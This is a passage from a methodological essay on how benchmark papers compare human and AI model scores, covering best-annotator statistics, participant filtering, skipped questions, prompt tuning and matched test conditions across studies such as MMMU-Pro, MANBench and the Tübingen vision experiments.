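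From a starting point of 50%, a rater one standard deviation better than average raises the chance of success by about three percentage points, while a pair one standard deviation easier than average raises it by 16 to 22 points. Accuracy therefore depended far more on which conversations people judged than on who judged them. A questionnaire on social skills didn't identify better raters in the audio and video groups. Its scores correlated with accuracy in the text group (*r* = 0.29), but nobody in that group did much better than guessing, and the researchers treat the result with caution.

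If *FriendBench* had reported a worst-to-best range for text, the top would have been around 75%, 19 points above the best model. People would have seemed far ahead of models on a task that neither could do. The average and the majority vote give the correct impression, as does *FriendBench*, which warns readers not to treat the top scorers as experts.

The same caution applies to the best model. If nine models guessed independently on 96 pairs, we would expect the top score to be about 58%, and the best text model scored 56.2%. Several of these models nearly always gave the same answer, which lowers the expected top score, but 56.2% is still not distinguishable from guessing. The top audio score of 66.7% is too high to explain by guessing, even as the best of 12.

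The majority vote and the best model did not differ reliably in any format. But with 96 pairs, a test can detect only a large gap. The 95% interval for a score of 66.7% runs from 57% to 75%. The results are compatible with equal accuracy or with a lead of several points for either side.

The scores also don't show that people and models answered differently. In video, the majority vote correctly identified 70% of the pairs who knew each other and 75% of the strangers. The best model correctly identified 42% and 92%, because it answered "stranger" three times out of four. Girard and colleagues separate this tendency to answer "stranger" from the ability to tell the two types of pair apart, which they measure with the statistic *d*′. In video, *d*′ was nearly the same for the vote (1.16) and the model (1.12).

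Favouring one answer lowers accuracy when both answers are equally common. Under the usual assumptions behind *d*′, the same model would have scored about 71% in video if it had favoured neither answer, and the best audio model would have scored about 73%. So the models may be somewhat better at telling friends from strangers than their accuracy suggests. It isn't clear why they answer "stranger" more often. It may be because most people who meet in front of a camera are strangers, but that wouldn't explain why some models favoured "familiar" just as heavily, or why one audio model gave that answer for all 96 pairs.

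Human accuracy rose by about 4.5 points from audio to video, while the top model score stayed at 66.7%.

### The human scores of MMMU-Pro

*MMMU-Pro* adds answer options, removes questions that language models could answer without the image, and includes a version in which the whole question appears as a screenshot or photo. It reports human expert scores of 73.0% (low), 80.8% (medium) and 85.4% (high).

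The researchers judged a new human study too slow and expensive, so they estimated human scores on *MMMU-Pro* from the answers the 90 students had given to the original questions. Of the 1,730 questions in *MMMU-Pro*, 577 came from the set the students had answered.

The estimate depends on whether a student had written out a solution. If so, the researchers assumed that a correct answer would still be correct with ten options. If not, they treated the answer as a guess and gave credit for only a small share of those questions. The counts are as follows:

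| | Right, with a written solution | Right, without one | Wrong | Estimated right with ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 413 | 22 | 142 | 421 (73.0%) |
| Medium | 462 | 12 | 103 | 466 (80.8%) |
| High | 491 | 20 | 66 | 493 (85.4%) |

The low row needed a correction because its four counts, as printed in the paper, add up to 625 questions instead of 577. The number of correct answers without a solution is printed as 95, which is also the number of wrong answers with a solution, so somebody probably copied the wrong column. With 22 right and 47 wrong in the group without solutions, the counts add up to 577 and give 435 correct answers with four options. That is 75.4%, the figure the paper reports for that row.

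The formula for guesses also has a problem. According to the text, the researchers picked one of the new options at random, which should succeed about one time in ten. The printed formula instead uses the share of questions that had no written solution. That share need not equal the chance of a lucky guess, but it happens to be 12% for the low row and 8% for the other two, so the results are similar. For the high row, the formula gives 495 correct answers, while the paper has 493, the sum of its estimates for the six disciplines. None of this changes a score by more than about half a point.

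The assumption about written solutions matters much more, because it limits how far the estimates could fall, whatever the new options were. Even if every answer without a written solution had become wrong, the three scores would have dropped by only 3.8, 2.1 and 3.5 points. GPT-4o, which actually took the test with ten options, dropped by 10.7 points, from 64.7% to 54.0%.

Some of the model's loss came from fewer lucky guesses. By the guessing formula given earlier, that alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score to about 58%, so the new options probably also caused it to make some new mistakes. They might have misled some students too. A written solution makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, particularly in subjects where several answers sound plausible. The paper calls its estimate a lower bound on human performance. The estimate is conservative about guesses but doesn't account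 for errors the new options might have caused.

The researchers assumed that people would do equally well on the text and screenshot versions, so they used the same human scores for both. That seems reasonable for adults reading a clear screenshot. But when a model's score drops from the text version to the screenshot version and the human score doesn't, only the model's result was measured. The researchers acknowledge that using estimates may have biased the human scores.

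The scores by subject deserve even less weight, because each subject has only 9 to 28 questions. The 40% for history in the low row is based on ten questions.

### What it means to pass 88.6%

The top model score in the original *MMMU* results was 59.4%, well below even the worst human row, so it didn't matter much what the best row represented. It matters now because models score much higher. Vals AI, an independent testing company, has run 93 model configurations on the four-option version of *MMMU-Pro*. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 90.6%, Claude Opus 5 was second with 89.9%, and six models were above 88.6%. Vals AI concluded that the leading models had slightly surpassed the upper end of human expert performance. It has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because the scores no longer separate the best models.

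Newer models score in the same range. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. All three are also above the 85.4% that *MMMU-Pro* estimates for its high human-expert baseline with ten options.

Vals AI compares model scores on about 1,700 questions with human scores on a different but overlapping set of 900. The mismatch is harmless for the high group, which scored 88.6% both on the 900 questions and on the 577 that the two benchmarks share. Vals AI puts the standard deviation of a model's score at about one point, so Claude Fable 5.1 is probably above 88.6%, while the models at 88.8% or 89.0% could be above or below it.

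Passing 88.6% does not mean that a model has outperformed the best of the 90 students, who very likely scored higher than any model on the list. Even if all 90 had been equally able, about 15 to 18 of them would be expected to get at least 27 of their 30 questions (90%) right. The best student would also have been lucky, so the score would be weak evidence of whether the student or the model is better at the subject.

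It is sounder to compare the model with the mean annotator. If each student belongs to exactly one row, the average of the three rows is the mean-annotator score, however the researchers ranked the students. That average is 82.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points for students like these on the same questions. Claude Fable 5.1 scores about eight points higher, far more than chance can explain. It gets more of these questions right than a typical college senior working in their own subject with a textbook, and it does so across all 30 subjects, whereas the human score required different students for each subject.

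It is unclear how far this applies beyond college seniors. The paper calls its students experts, but practising radiologists or electrical engineers might score considerably higher in their own fields. *MMMU* cautions that its scores don't map directly onto the "90th percentile of skilled adults", a level that some researchers use to define expert AI.

A report that followed the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard would have stated much of what had to be inferred here. For full marks, a report must briefly justify the summary statistics it uses for the human results, give a measure of uncertainty, and disclose any important differences between the human test and the model's, for example that people answered only the questions in their own specialism. Other items cover the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time and resources they had, and what motivated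 them to do well.

The standard is newer than *MMMU* and covers a different field, so the researchers can't be blamed for not following it. They reported the number of students, their level of study and the use of textbooks. To meet the standard fully on the scores themselves, they would also have needed to justify the three rows by explaining how they formed them, and to give a measure of uncertainty. A best score can be a sensible choice when the claim is that a model outperforms everyone who took the test. Readers then need to know how many people took it and how many questions each person answered, because those numbers determine how much of the best score could be luck.

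## Who is recruited, who is excluded and which questions are skipped

Before comparing a model with the range of human scores, researchers choose whom to test and whose answers to keep, and some let people skip questions. Each of these choices can change the highest and lowest human scores, in some cases by more than ten points.

### Groups that differ in training

*EXACT* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people and models can judge how well someone performs a physical skill. The benchmark has 3,521 questions on 11 activities, including basketball, violin, bike repair and CPR. Each question pairs a short video with five comments that a coach might make and asks which one fits, so chance is 20%. Coaches and other professionals with more than ten years' experience scored 82.0%. People without professional expertise in the activity scored 61.9%, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored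 44.7%.

The gap between experts and non-experts is widest for bike repair (26 points) and narrowest for cooking (14 points). That makes sense if experience explains the gap, since most adults have cooked but few have repaired many bicycles.

The experts who took the test had one advantage, which was that people with similar training had approved the questions. The correct answers came from expert commentary, and 16 experts then reviewed the questions. The researchers removed any question where a reviewer found that the video didn't support the correct answer or that another option was also valid. The paper doesn't give the size of either group of test takers or state whether any reviewers also took the test.

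*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports every participant's score. Its questions present photographs, spectra or other laboratory records and ask what is happening or what to do next. Five undergraduates and five PhD participants, all with laboratory experience, wrote answers to the same 100 questions on organic synthesis without reference works or AI tools. Two language models marked each answer from 0 to 3, using a scoring guide that experts had written for that question. The percentages below are therefore shares of the available points, not of questions answered correctly.

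| | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 27.4 | 31.0 | 34.4 |
| PhD participants | 40.8 | 45.9 | 48.4 |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 43.7%. It did better than all five undergraduates and one of the PhD participants.

The two groups' scores don't overlap. If group membership were unrelated to score, all five of the highest scores would come from the PhD group by chance 1 time in 252. Training is the obvious explanation, although people who go on to a PhD may also have been better at this kind of problem to begin with.

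Without the labels, the same ten people's scores would only show a range of 27.4% to 48.4%, with the model in the upper part. Readers couldn't tell whether the top score came from a trained chemist or a lucky beginner. With the labels, they can see that the model does better than undergraduates and nearly as well as people with several more years of training. They can also predict that another undergraduate from a similar background would score around 31%, which they couldn't do from an anonymous best or worst score.

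The mean of a mixed group isn't much better, because it depends on the mix of participants. All ten participants average 38.5%, about five points below the model. If there were eight undergraduates and two PhD participants, and each group's average stayed the same, the overall mean would be 34.0% and the model's lead would nearly double.

The 2.2-point gap between the model and the PhD mean is too small to rely on. It was 0.9 points when marked by GPT-5.5 and 3.6 when marked by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other marking model. Li and colleagues had experts re-mark a sample of Claude's answers, and the results were close to the automatic marks, but they report no such check for the human answers.

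A model can also look superhuman because the researchers tested people who lacked the necessary knowledge. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced MERA Multi, a benchmark with 18 tasks. One of them, UniScienceVQA, requires expert knowledge of science. GPT-4.1 scores 0.25 out of 1 on it, and the human baseline is 0.13. But the paper discloses that the human answers came from ordinary crowd workers, so the model outperformed people who mostly didn't know the subject. For three other tasks, the researchers also recruited experts. On the school science questions in those tasks, the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time and the crowd workers 68%.

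Many benchmark papers give even less information about their participants. In the audit by Kang and colleagues, 28 of the 49 reports with a human evaluation omitted the number of participants. Under the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard, reports should give that number and mention anything about recruitment that is likely to have biased the sample.

### Removing annotators

The crowd workers for MERA Multi received control questions with known answers as they worked, and each mistake lowered their skill rating. Afterwards, Chervyakov and colleagues removed workers who consistently made errors and whose answers didn't match the majority's. They then combined the remaining answers, usually from five people per question, into a single human score for each task.

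A filter like this makes the combined answers more reliable, but the lowest remaining score is then that of the worst person who passed the filter, not the worst person who took the test. It therefore depends heavily on how strict the researchers were. MERA Multi doesn't report a worst-annotator score, but papers that do should say which annotators they removed before calculating it.

Filtering people by accuracy raises their average score even when everyone is equally able. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, and the researchers remove anyone with fewer than seven right. They would remove about 12% of people, all by chance. The rest would average 83% on those ten questions, but only 80% on new ones. As with best scores, researchers can avoid this bias by filtering on one set of questions and scoring on another. In MERA Multi, the human scores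 are based on answers to control tasks, so some questions may have been used for both filtering and scoring.

Filtering on agreement also penalises people who are right when most others are wrong. In the ten-item example near the start, B and C each got seven items right. B matched the majority answer on eight items and C on six, so the filter would remove C before B. But C was the only person who got item 10 right, so removing C lowers the any-annotator score from 10 to 9 and raises the mean from 7.3 to 7.5.

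Excluding annotators who often disagree with the majority usually raises the average human score, because the majority is right on most questions and these annotators tend to be wrong. The effect on a majority vote is smaller, since the others would have outvoted most of them anyway.

Chervyakov and colleagues spread ten differently worded prompts across the questions in each task. Some wordings lowered the models' scores, but the researchers kept all the results because they wanted an average over different wordings. Removing the weakest annotators while keeping the weakest prompts gives people a small advantage over models.

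Some filtering is still necessary, because some people in online studies aren't trying. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), which examined what makes solutions to combinatorial problems easy to interpret, excluded 41 of the 114 people who completed its first online study. Fourteen had failed both catch trials, which test whether participants are paying attention, and 30 had repeatedly pressed a button meant for duplicated solutions, with three people in both groups. Experts can fail such checks too. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), a comparison that used only text, recruited 202 neuroscientists and excluded 31, some of them for failing catch trials.

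As with the test of reading emotions from eyes, a few people clicking at random can determine the worst score. They also lower the mean. If one person in ten clicks at random on a four-option test and the others average 85%, the mean falls to 79%.

It is better to filter participants on effort than on correct answers, because people who try hard but are bad at the task then stay in the sample, and the worst score still reflects a real attempt. Kang and colleagues rejected people who couldn't complete the screen calibration or finish the session in time, and they excluded one person for clicking through the questions. Everyone they kept failed at most two of eight attention checks, and 84 of the 100 people in the main online study passed all eight. None of these rules depends on whether a participant's answers match other people's.

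When researchers set exclusion rules also matters. *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?* (2022), a review of research on human-robot interaction, describes exclusion criteria as rules meant to apply before a study takes place. Researchers who choose a filter after seeing the answers can determine the human score, even unintentionally.

### The "best human" on MANBench

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed *MANBench* partly to address the problem of small human samples. The benchmark has 1,314 multiple-choice questions in nine tasks, from counting objects to solving visual puzzles. They divided the questions into ten sets of about 131 and recruited 575 people in China, mainly through social media and personal contacts. These participants averaged 62.26%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 59.97%. The results table also lists a "best human" with 90.87%.

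The "best human" was one of five university students who had taken part in an earlier pilot to check the questions. The student was 21, had a strong background in mathematics and computer science, had competed in algorithm contests and had the highest grades in the class. Because this student was not one of the 575, the two human rows are not the average and the maximum of one group, although they look like it.

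The student also worked for much longer, spending 14.3 hours on the test, or about 50 seconds per question answered. The other participants received two dollars for a survey estimated to take 20 minutes, which is about nine seconds per question if each survey contained a full set of 131 questions. The real figure may be higher, because the researchers also estimated that the whole benchmark would take about ten hours, or 27 seconds per question. Either way, time and motivation probably explain some of the 29-point gap between the two human rows, just as practice time may explain part of the gap between the two original ImageNet annotators.

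The student's published score of 90.87% also depends on how the researchers treated skipped questions. Participants could skip any that seemed too hard or ambiguous. The student answered 1,021 questions and got 934 right, or 91.5%. To get the published score, the researchers took the student's accuracy on the answered questions in each task and weighted the tasks by their full number of questions. The result is equivalent to about 1,194 correct answers, 260 more than the student gave, which in effect counts 89% of the 293 unanswered questions as correct.

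If a person answers a share *a* of the questions with accuracy *s*, and would have had accuracy *u* on the rest, their score on the whole benchmark is

*S* = *as* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

The student answered 77.7% of the questions (*a*) and got 91.5% of those right (*s*). Counting the unanswered questions as wrong (*u* = 0) gives a score of 71.1%. Assuming the student would have guessed one in four of them correctly gives about 76.7%.

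Chervyakov and colleagues apply the stricter rule to models, but to whole tasks instead of single questions. They multiply a model's score on the tasks it attempted by the share of the benchmark it attempted. They tested GPT-4.1 only on images, so its score drops from 0.478 to 0.159. The same calculation lowers the student's 91.5% to 71.1%.

The student still outscored the best model of the time under both rules, but by 11 to 17 points instead of 31. The student took the test in Chinese, and the highest model score on that version was 60.12%, so the difference in language barely affects the overall comparison.

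In some tasks, the choice of rule changes the ranking. The scores in the table are percentages, and the model scores come from the Chinese version. Questions in "Transmorphic Understanding" are about the emotion or scene an image suggests.

| | Questions answered | Student, as published | Student, with guesses | Student, unanswered wrong | Average person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
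| Image Consistency | 158 of 158 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 57.0 |
| Puzzles | 81 of 163 | 86.4 | 55.5 | 42.9 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| Transmorphic Understanding | 74 of 147 | 90.5 | 58.0 | 45.6 | 60.9 | 72.8 |
| Text-image Understanding | 100 of 149 | 89.0 | 68.0 | 59.7 | 76.5 | 88.6 |
| All nine tasks | 1,021 of 1,314 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 71.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 |

On Puzzles, the published score suggests that a talented person can manage most of the questions, but the student answered only half. On Transmorphic and Text-image Understanding, the student scores below both the average person and the best model if unanswered questions count as guesses or mistakes.

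The paper doesn't explain why the student left those questions unanswered. It says the pilot students completed all the tasks, which doesn't fit this student's results. The gaps aren't random, because the student answered every question in two of the tasks and only half in two others.

The student may have skipped the questions that looked hardest, in which case 90.87% is much too high. But they answered 81 of 163 questions in one task and 74 of 147 in another, almost exactly half each time, which would be an odd coincidence if they had decided on each question separately. Perhaps they never saw the other half, for example because the researchers added questions after the pilot. If the unanswered questions were no harder than the others, the published figure could be about right.

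The same uncertainty affects the average score, which matters more for the paper's conclusions. The 575 participants could skip questions too. Zhou and colleagues calculated the average accuracy on each question and then averaged over questions, but they don't say whether a skipped question counted as wrong. If they left skips out, the average of 62.26% is too high for a fair comparison with models that answered everything. The average participant's score would fall below 60.12% if they had skipped only five of the 131 questions and skips were counted as wrong, or eight if skips were scored as random guesses. The paper's conclusion that even leading models fall short of average human performance could therefore depend on a few skipped questions per person.

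Scoring the models on only the 1,021 questions that the student answered would not fully solve the problem. If the student skipped questions that looked hard, the remaining ones favor the student over the models. A simpler solution is to require an answer to every question and let people flag the ones they find ambiguous.

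## Giving people and models the same task

If people may skip questions and models may not, their scores measure performance on different tasks. Differences in briefing, practice, access to reference books or marking cause the same problem. To match conditions, researchers give people and models the same items, instructions, information and answer options, and score both by the same rules. They can't match conditions completely, since a person clicks on an icon while a model returns text or a list of probabilities, but they can remove the differences most likely to change the scores and report the rest.

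### What needs to match

The table lists eight features of a test, with a mismatch in each direction.

| | Favours people | Favours models |
|---|---|---|
| Items | People approved the items, or answer an easier subset | The model trained on the same items |
| Instructions | People can ask what a question means | Researchers reworded the prompt until the model did well |
| Worked examples | People practise first | The prompt contains solved examples that people never see |
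| Feedback | People learn after each answer whether it was right | Researchers adjust the model using marked answers to similar items |
| Answer options | People choose from four options and the model writes its own answer | The model chooses from four options and people write their own answers |
| Outside help | People can use textbooks | The model can search the web or run code |
| Attempts | People can go back and change answers | Any correct answer in several runs counts |
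| Scoring | A program rejects a model's correct answer because of its format | A typing error costs a person a point |

Some of these mismatches can affect scores more than any real difference in ability. For instance, marking a model correct if any of several runs gives the right answer inflates its score in the same way that the any-annotator score inflates the human one.

The right test conditions depend on the claim. To find out whether a model reads X-rays better than the radiologists in a hospital, researchers should give the radiologists their usual time and equipment. A study of whether a neural network recognises objects as well as people do at a glance should instead show people each image only briefly. Both comparisons can be fair, but a model that beats people in the second may still lose to people who can look for as long as they like.

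### Random order

People improve during a test as they learn what the questions are like, and get worse as they become tired or bored. They also remember earlier items, which can give away the answers to later ones. A model usually receives each item in a new conversation, so the order of the items doesn't affect its answers.

Suppose a test has 100 equally hard questions, 50 about colour followed by 50 about position. A person starts with an 85% chance of answering correctly, which falls steadily to 75% as they tire. Their expected score is 82.5% on colour and 77.5% on position. Anyone who saw only those two scores would think that people find position harder.

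Shuffling the questions separately for each person solves this problem, because both types are then equally likely to come early or late, and the expected score is 80% on each. Counterbalancing also solves it, by having half of the people start with colour and half with position. It is safer when only a few people take part, because a handful of random orders can easily put most of the position questions near the end. One random order shared by everyone doesn't help much, since the same questions then come last for all of them.

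Neither method removes the tiredness. The person still scores 80% overall, five points lower than if they had been fresh for every question. A model with a steady 82% would score higher, although the person was better at the start. Researchers can check for tiredness by comparing people's accuracy early and late in the session, and they can reduce it with breaks or shorter tests.

Shuffling doesn't solve the memory problem either. If a benchmark contains a photograph and an altered version of it, anyone shown both will see one first and may remember it when they see the other. The surest remedy is to show each person only one of the two.

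In a small follow-up to *GestaltBench*, Pu and colleagues built 16 puzzles and gave them to seven people in a fixed order. Each puzzle had nine pictures, and people had to select every picture that contained a given target. They solved 96% of the puzzles with hidden words and 32% of those with hidden animals. That difference is far too large to blame on tiredness over 16 puzzles, but the fixed order would have made a five-point difference hard to interpret.

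### Limited and tuned prompts

People often learn about a task from more than its written instructions. They see examples, ask the experimenter questions, and find out during practice what kind of answer is expected. If a model gets only one sentence of instructions, some of its mistakes may come from misunderstanding the task. A low score then shows poor performance but not necessarily a lack of competence. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines.

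Giving every model the same instructions doesn't solve this, because the same wording can evidently help one model and hurt another's score. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial models on eye charts by asking which way each symbol pointed. With identical instructions and the models in their fast modes, GPT scored 97% and Gemini 43%. Adding a rule for reading the symbols helped only Grok, while Claude and Gemini scored lower.

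Repeating the question wouldn't have revealed the problem, because Gemini was 96% consistent with itself in fast mode. Its mistakes also tended towards one direction, "right". The accuracy score alone doesn't show whether it failed to make out the symbols or misapplied the instructions.

Tuning a prompt on the test items causes the opposite problem, because it inflates the model's score. If researchers try 20 wordings and report the best result, they benefit from luck, just as they do when they report the best of 20 annotators. With 300 items and a true accuracy of 70%, the best of 20 independent results would be about five points too high on average. The real bias is usually smaller, since a model gives many of the same answers whatever the wording. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on separate items.

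Researchers can also report two model scores. For one, they give the model the same written briefing and examples that people received, which makes the score a fairer comparison with those people. For the other, they use the prompt that worked best on separate items, which makes the score a better guide to what the model can do with expert help.

### Object recognition in 200 milliseconds

Laboratory experiments at the University of Tübingen show how much work it takes to match a task carefully between people and models. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three neural networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They distorted photographs in twelve ways, such as blurring, rotation, lower contrast and added noise. Many of the distortions came in eight strengths, from none to so strong that the object was barely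 visible.

Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds:

1. A small square showed people where to look for 300 milliseconds.
2. The photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds.
3. A noise pattern, called a mask, replaced it for another 200 milliseconds.
4. Sixteen icons appeared for 1.5 seconds, and the person clicked on one.

The networks process an image in a single pass from input to output, while later stages of vision in the human brain also send signals back to earlier ones. The researchers used the short exposure and the mask to limit this feedback, so that people also had to rely mostly on a single pass. People sat in a dark room with their heads on a chin rest, 123 cm from the screen. Each photograph was about 6.5 cm wide and took up three degrees of the visual field at that distance.

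ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have put people at a disadvantage, since few people can name a hundred breeds of dog. The researchers therefore grouped some of the classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. For each network, they summed the probabilities of the classes in each category and took the category with the highest total as the answer.

Each experiment had three to six participants, all students, one of whom was also an author of the paper. They practised for about ten minutes and then classified 1,120 or 1,280 photographs in random order, without seeing any photograph twice. The researchers balanced the distortion strengths within each category. Participants saw their average score after each block of photographs but didn't learn which answers were wrong.

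The experiments collected 82,880 trials from very few people, whereas *MMMU* tested 90 students on 30 questions each. For a person with 70% accuracy, a score over 1,280 photographs would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only 1.3 percentage points. Each person's score is therefore precise, but five or six students are too few to show how much people in general differ.

People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and colour-reversed photographs. People were slightly better with low contrast and two other distortions, and much better with noise, blur, rotation and the remaining distortions.

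Several mismatches remained, and the paper's detailed methods section makes it possible to identify them:

- **Image area.** In half of the experiments, people saw whole photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks received only the central 224 by 224, or 77% of the area. This favoured people.
- **Missed answers.** People failed to click in time on 1.9% of trials, which counted as mistakes. The networks always answered. This favoured the networks, but by less than two points.
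- **Adding up probabilities.** More than a hundred ImageNet classes are dog breeds. If a network is completely unsure and gives all 1,000 classes the same probability, "dog" gets more than 10%, while a category with two classes gets 0.2%. The rule may have cost the networks some points on heavily distorted photographs. It doesn't explain all of their errors, since ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every photograph with strong noise.

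The researchers also checked whether the file format affected scores. Three people repeated the contrast experiment with images in a lossless format and scored 2.7 points higher on average. The networks improved too. All three people had already done the experiment with the original files, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

Training made far more difference than any of these details. New networks trained directly on distorted photographs outperformed people by a wide margin on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on every distortion except one kind of noise scored only 11% to 14% on that noise, while a network trained on it scored above 70%. People had only ten minutes of practice before their test, so the trained networks' lead is better evidence about training than about vision in general.

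### The 2021 experiments and newer models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) expanded the comparison to 17 sets of images and 52 models. The new sets included sketches, silhouettes and photographs altered to look like paintings. In 2018 each person had seen different photographs. This time several people saw the same images, so their mistakes could be compared image by image.

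The researchers also removed two of the earlier mismatches. They gave people and models images of the same size, 224 by 224 pixels, and seated people 107 cm from the screen so that the smaller images still filled three degrees of visual angle. They averaged the probabilities within each category instead of adding them, so "dog" no longer had an advantage.

For the new experiments, people first completed 320 practice trials with undistorted images. A beep sounded when they were wrong, and the screen showed the right answer. During the test, they saw only their average score after each block. They could earn a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy.

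The paper reports 85,120 trials with 90 observers, four to ten per set. The 90 is the sum over all 17 sets, so anyone who took part in several experiments may have been counted more than once. About 16,000 of the trials came from earlier work.

The table shows the average accuracy of five models on the distorted images, with the number of images in their training data.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy |
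|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% |

Noisy Student and ViT-L scored above the human average, and CLIP was close to it. The best models did better than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People were still ahead on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred photographs and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

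The averages leave out the undistorted images and every condition in which people scored below 20%. Leaving out the low-scoring conditions makes sense for comparing mistakes, because people who are guessing make mistakes at random. But it favours people when comparing accuracy, since models get no credit for recognising objects that people can't. The models led despite this, which makes their lead more convincing.

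However, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people might score higher with more time, and they call the human scores "feedforward performance", meaning what people can do in roughly a single pass.

Both sets of model results are now out of date. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2021 human data together with a range of models, including vision-language models. The models typically outperformed people on undistorted images, but people often still did better when the blur was strong. In 11 of the 65 distortion conditions, people did no better than chance, which left no human performance to compare with the models'.

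Newer models may do well on these tests partly because they were trained on similar images. Researchers trained the networks of 2018 on ordinary photographs, but they now use huge collections from the web that include blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six new distortions that are unlikely to appear in those collections. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers parts of it with stickers.

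For this test, 19 students completed 11,400 trials, an average of 600 each. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two more to choose among 16 categories. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. With 600 trials, luck moves a person's score by only about two points, so these best scores are more trustworthy than most. The researchers chose the distortion strengths so that, at the highest level, either people or a standard network would be guessing, instead of adjusting the test to people alone.

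*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), which uses the older Tübingen tests, cites this result as a turning point. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The general-purpose models in *LAION-C*, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now far out of date.

### The recognition gap

Even when people and models receive identical images, the choice of images can favour one side. In 2016, Ullman, Assif, Fetaya and Harari tested how little of a picture people need to recognise an object. They repeatedly cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution until more than half of the participants could no longer identify the object. A tiny reduction often made a recognisable patch unrecognisable.

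The recognition gap measures this drop as the share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable patch minus the share who recognise the slightly reduced version. If 90% recognise the first and 20% the second, the gap is 0.7. Ullman and colleagues found an average gap of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision systems on the same patches. They concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the models of the time lacked.

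But they had chosen the patches at exactly the point where people start to fail. To show why this matters, the invented figures below give the percentage of correct answers for patches of four sizes.

| Patch size | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 95 | 90 |
| 18 pixels | 93 | 20 |
| 16 pixels | 90 | 15 |
| 14 pixels | 20 | 10 |

The same data can make either people or the model look uniquely sensitive to small changes, depending on which patches researchers select. People's accuracy falls sharply between 16 and 14 pixels, where the gap is 0.70 for people and 0.05 for the model. The model's accuracy falls just as sharply between 20 and 18 pixels, where the gap is 0.70 for the model and 0.02 for people.

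In 2019, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix selected patches using a neural network instead of people. On these patches, the gap was fairly large for the network and small for people. However, their selection procedure differed from the one in 2016, so the results weren't directly comparable.

Funke and colleagues repeated the test in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020). They selected patches for a network using a procedure modelled on the one Ullman and colleagues had used for people. The network now had a large recognition gap too, and the difference between people and machines shrank.

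This removes the main evidence that only human vision fails suddenly. It doesn't show that people and networks use the same features, since they can both fail suddenly but on different parts of a picture. A fair comparison required testing people and the network on different patches, because the question was how suddenly each fails at its own limit.

### Sixty pictures for people and models

*GestaltBench* offers a more direct comparison. In its main evaluation, models received a hint about how each picture was made, followed by a question and a request to describe the picture in detail. For animals drawn with text characters, the hint was to ignore the characters and look at the overall shape. People answered questions that named only the type of answer, such as an animal or a word.

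Pu and colleagues therefore gave three models one of the 60-item forms that people had completed, with the same questions and the same scoring:

| | Main evaluation | 60-item form |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.6% | 18.3% |
| Two people | – | 66.7% |

The models' scores changed by less than three points, or fewer than two pictures out of 60. The wording of the questions therefore explains little or none of the gap.

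The two people averaged 40 of the 60 pictures right (about 67%), and the best of the three models got 18, a difference much too large to be luck. Two people are a very small group, but they don't seem to have been unusual, since the other five participants, who took a different form of the test, averaged about 66.3%.

The researchers had removed pictures that people couldn't recognise, which could still have favoured people. Any advantage should be greatest where they removed the most pictures. They kept only 306 of 800 black-and-white contour pictures of animals, but the best model in the main evaluation scored 88% on these and people scored 71%. They kept 394 of 400 scenes with a hidden word, so screening can't explain why people scored 83% on those and the best model scored 8%.

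Even with the same questions, people may have had an advantage because they can squint or lean back, which makes large hidden letters easier to read. The models had no tools for shrinking or blurring a picture, and a model with such tools might do much better. The result also covers only three models, none as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

### A short protocol

Most benchmark papers describe their human test much more briefly than the Tübingen studies do. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduces VisReason, a benchmark of 1,505 visual puzzles, and covers its human protocol in two paragraphs of an appendix. Ten graduate students answered questions in the areas they were good at. They received only the image and the question, had no access to the internet or AI tools, and followed the same answer-format rules as the models. They scored 71.4%, while the best model, Gemini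 3 Pro, scored 47.5%.

Most importantly, those two paragraphs say that people and models had the same information. They also say that the researchers matched people to topics. As with *MMMU*, the human score therefore combines specialists' scores, whereas each model had to answer every question.

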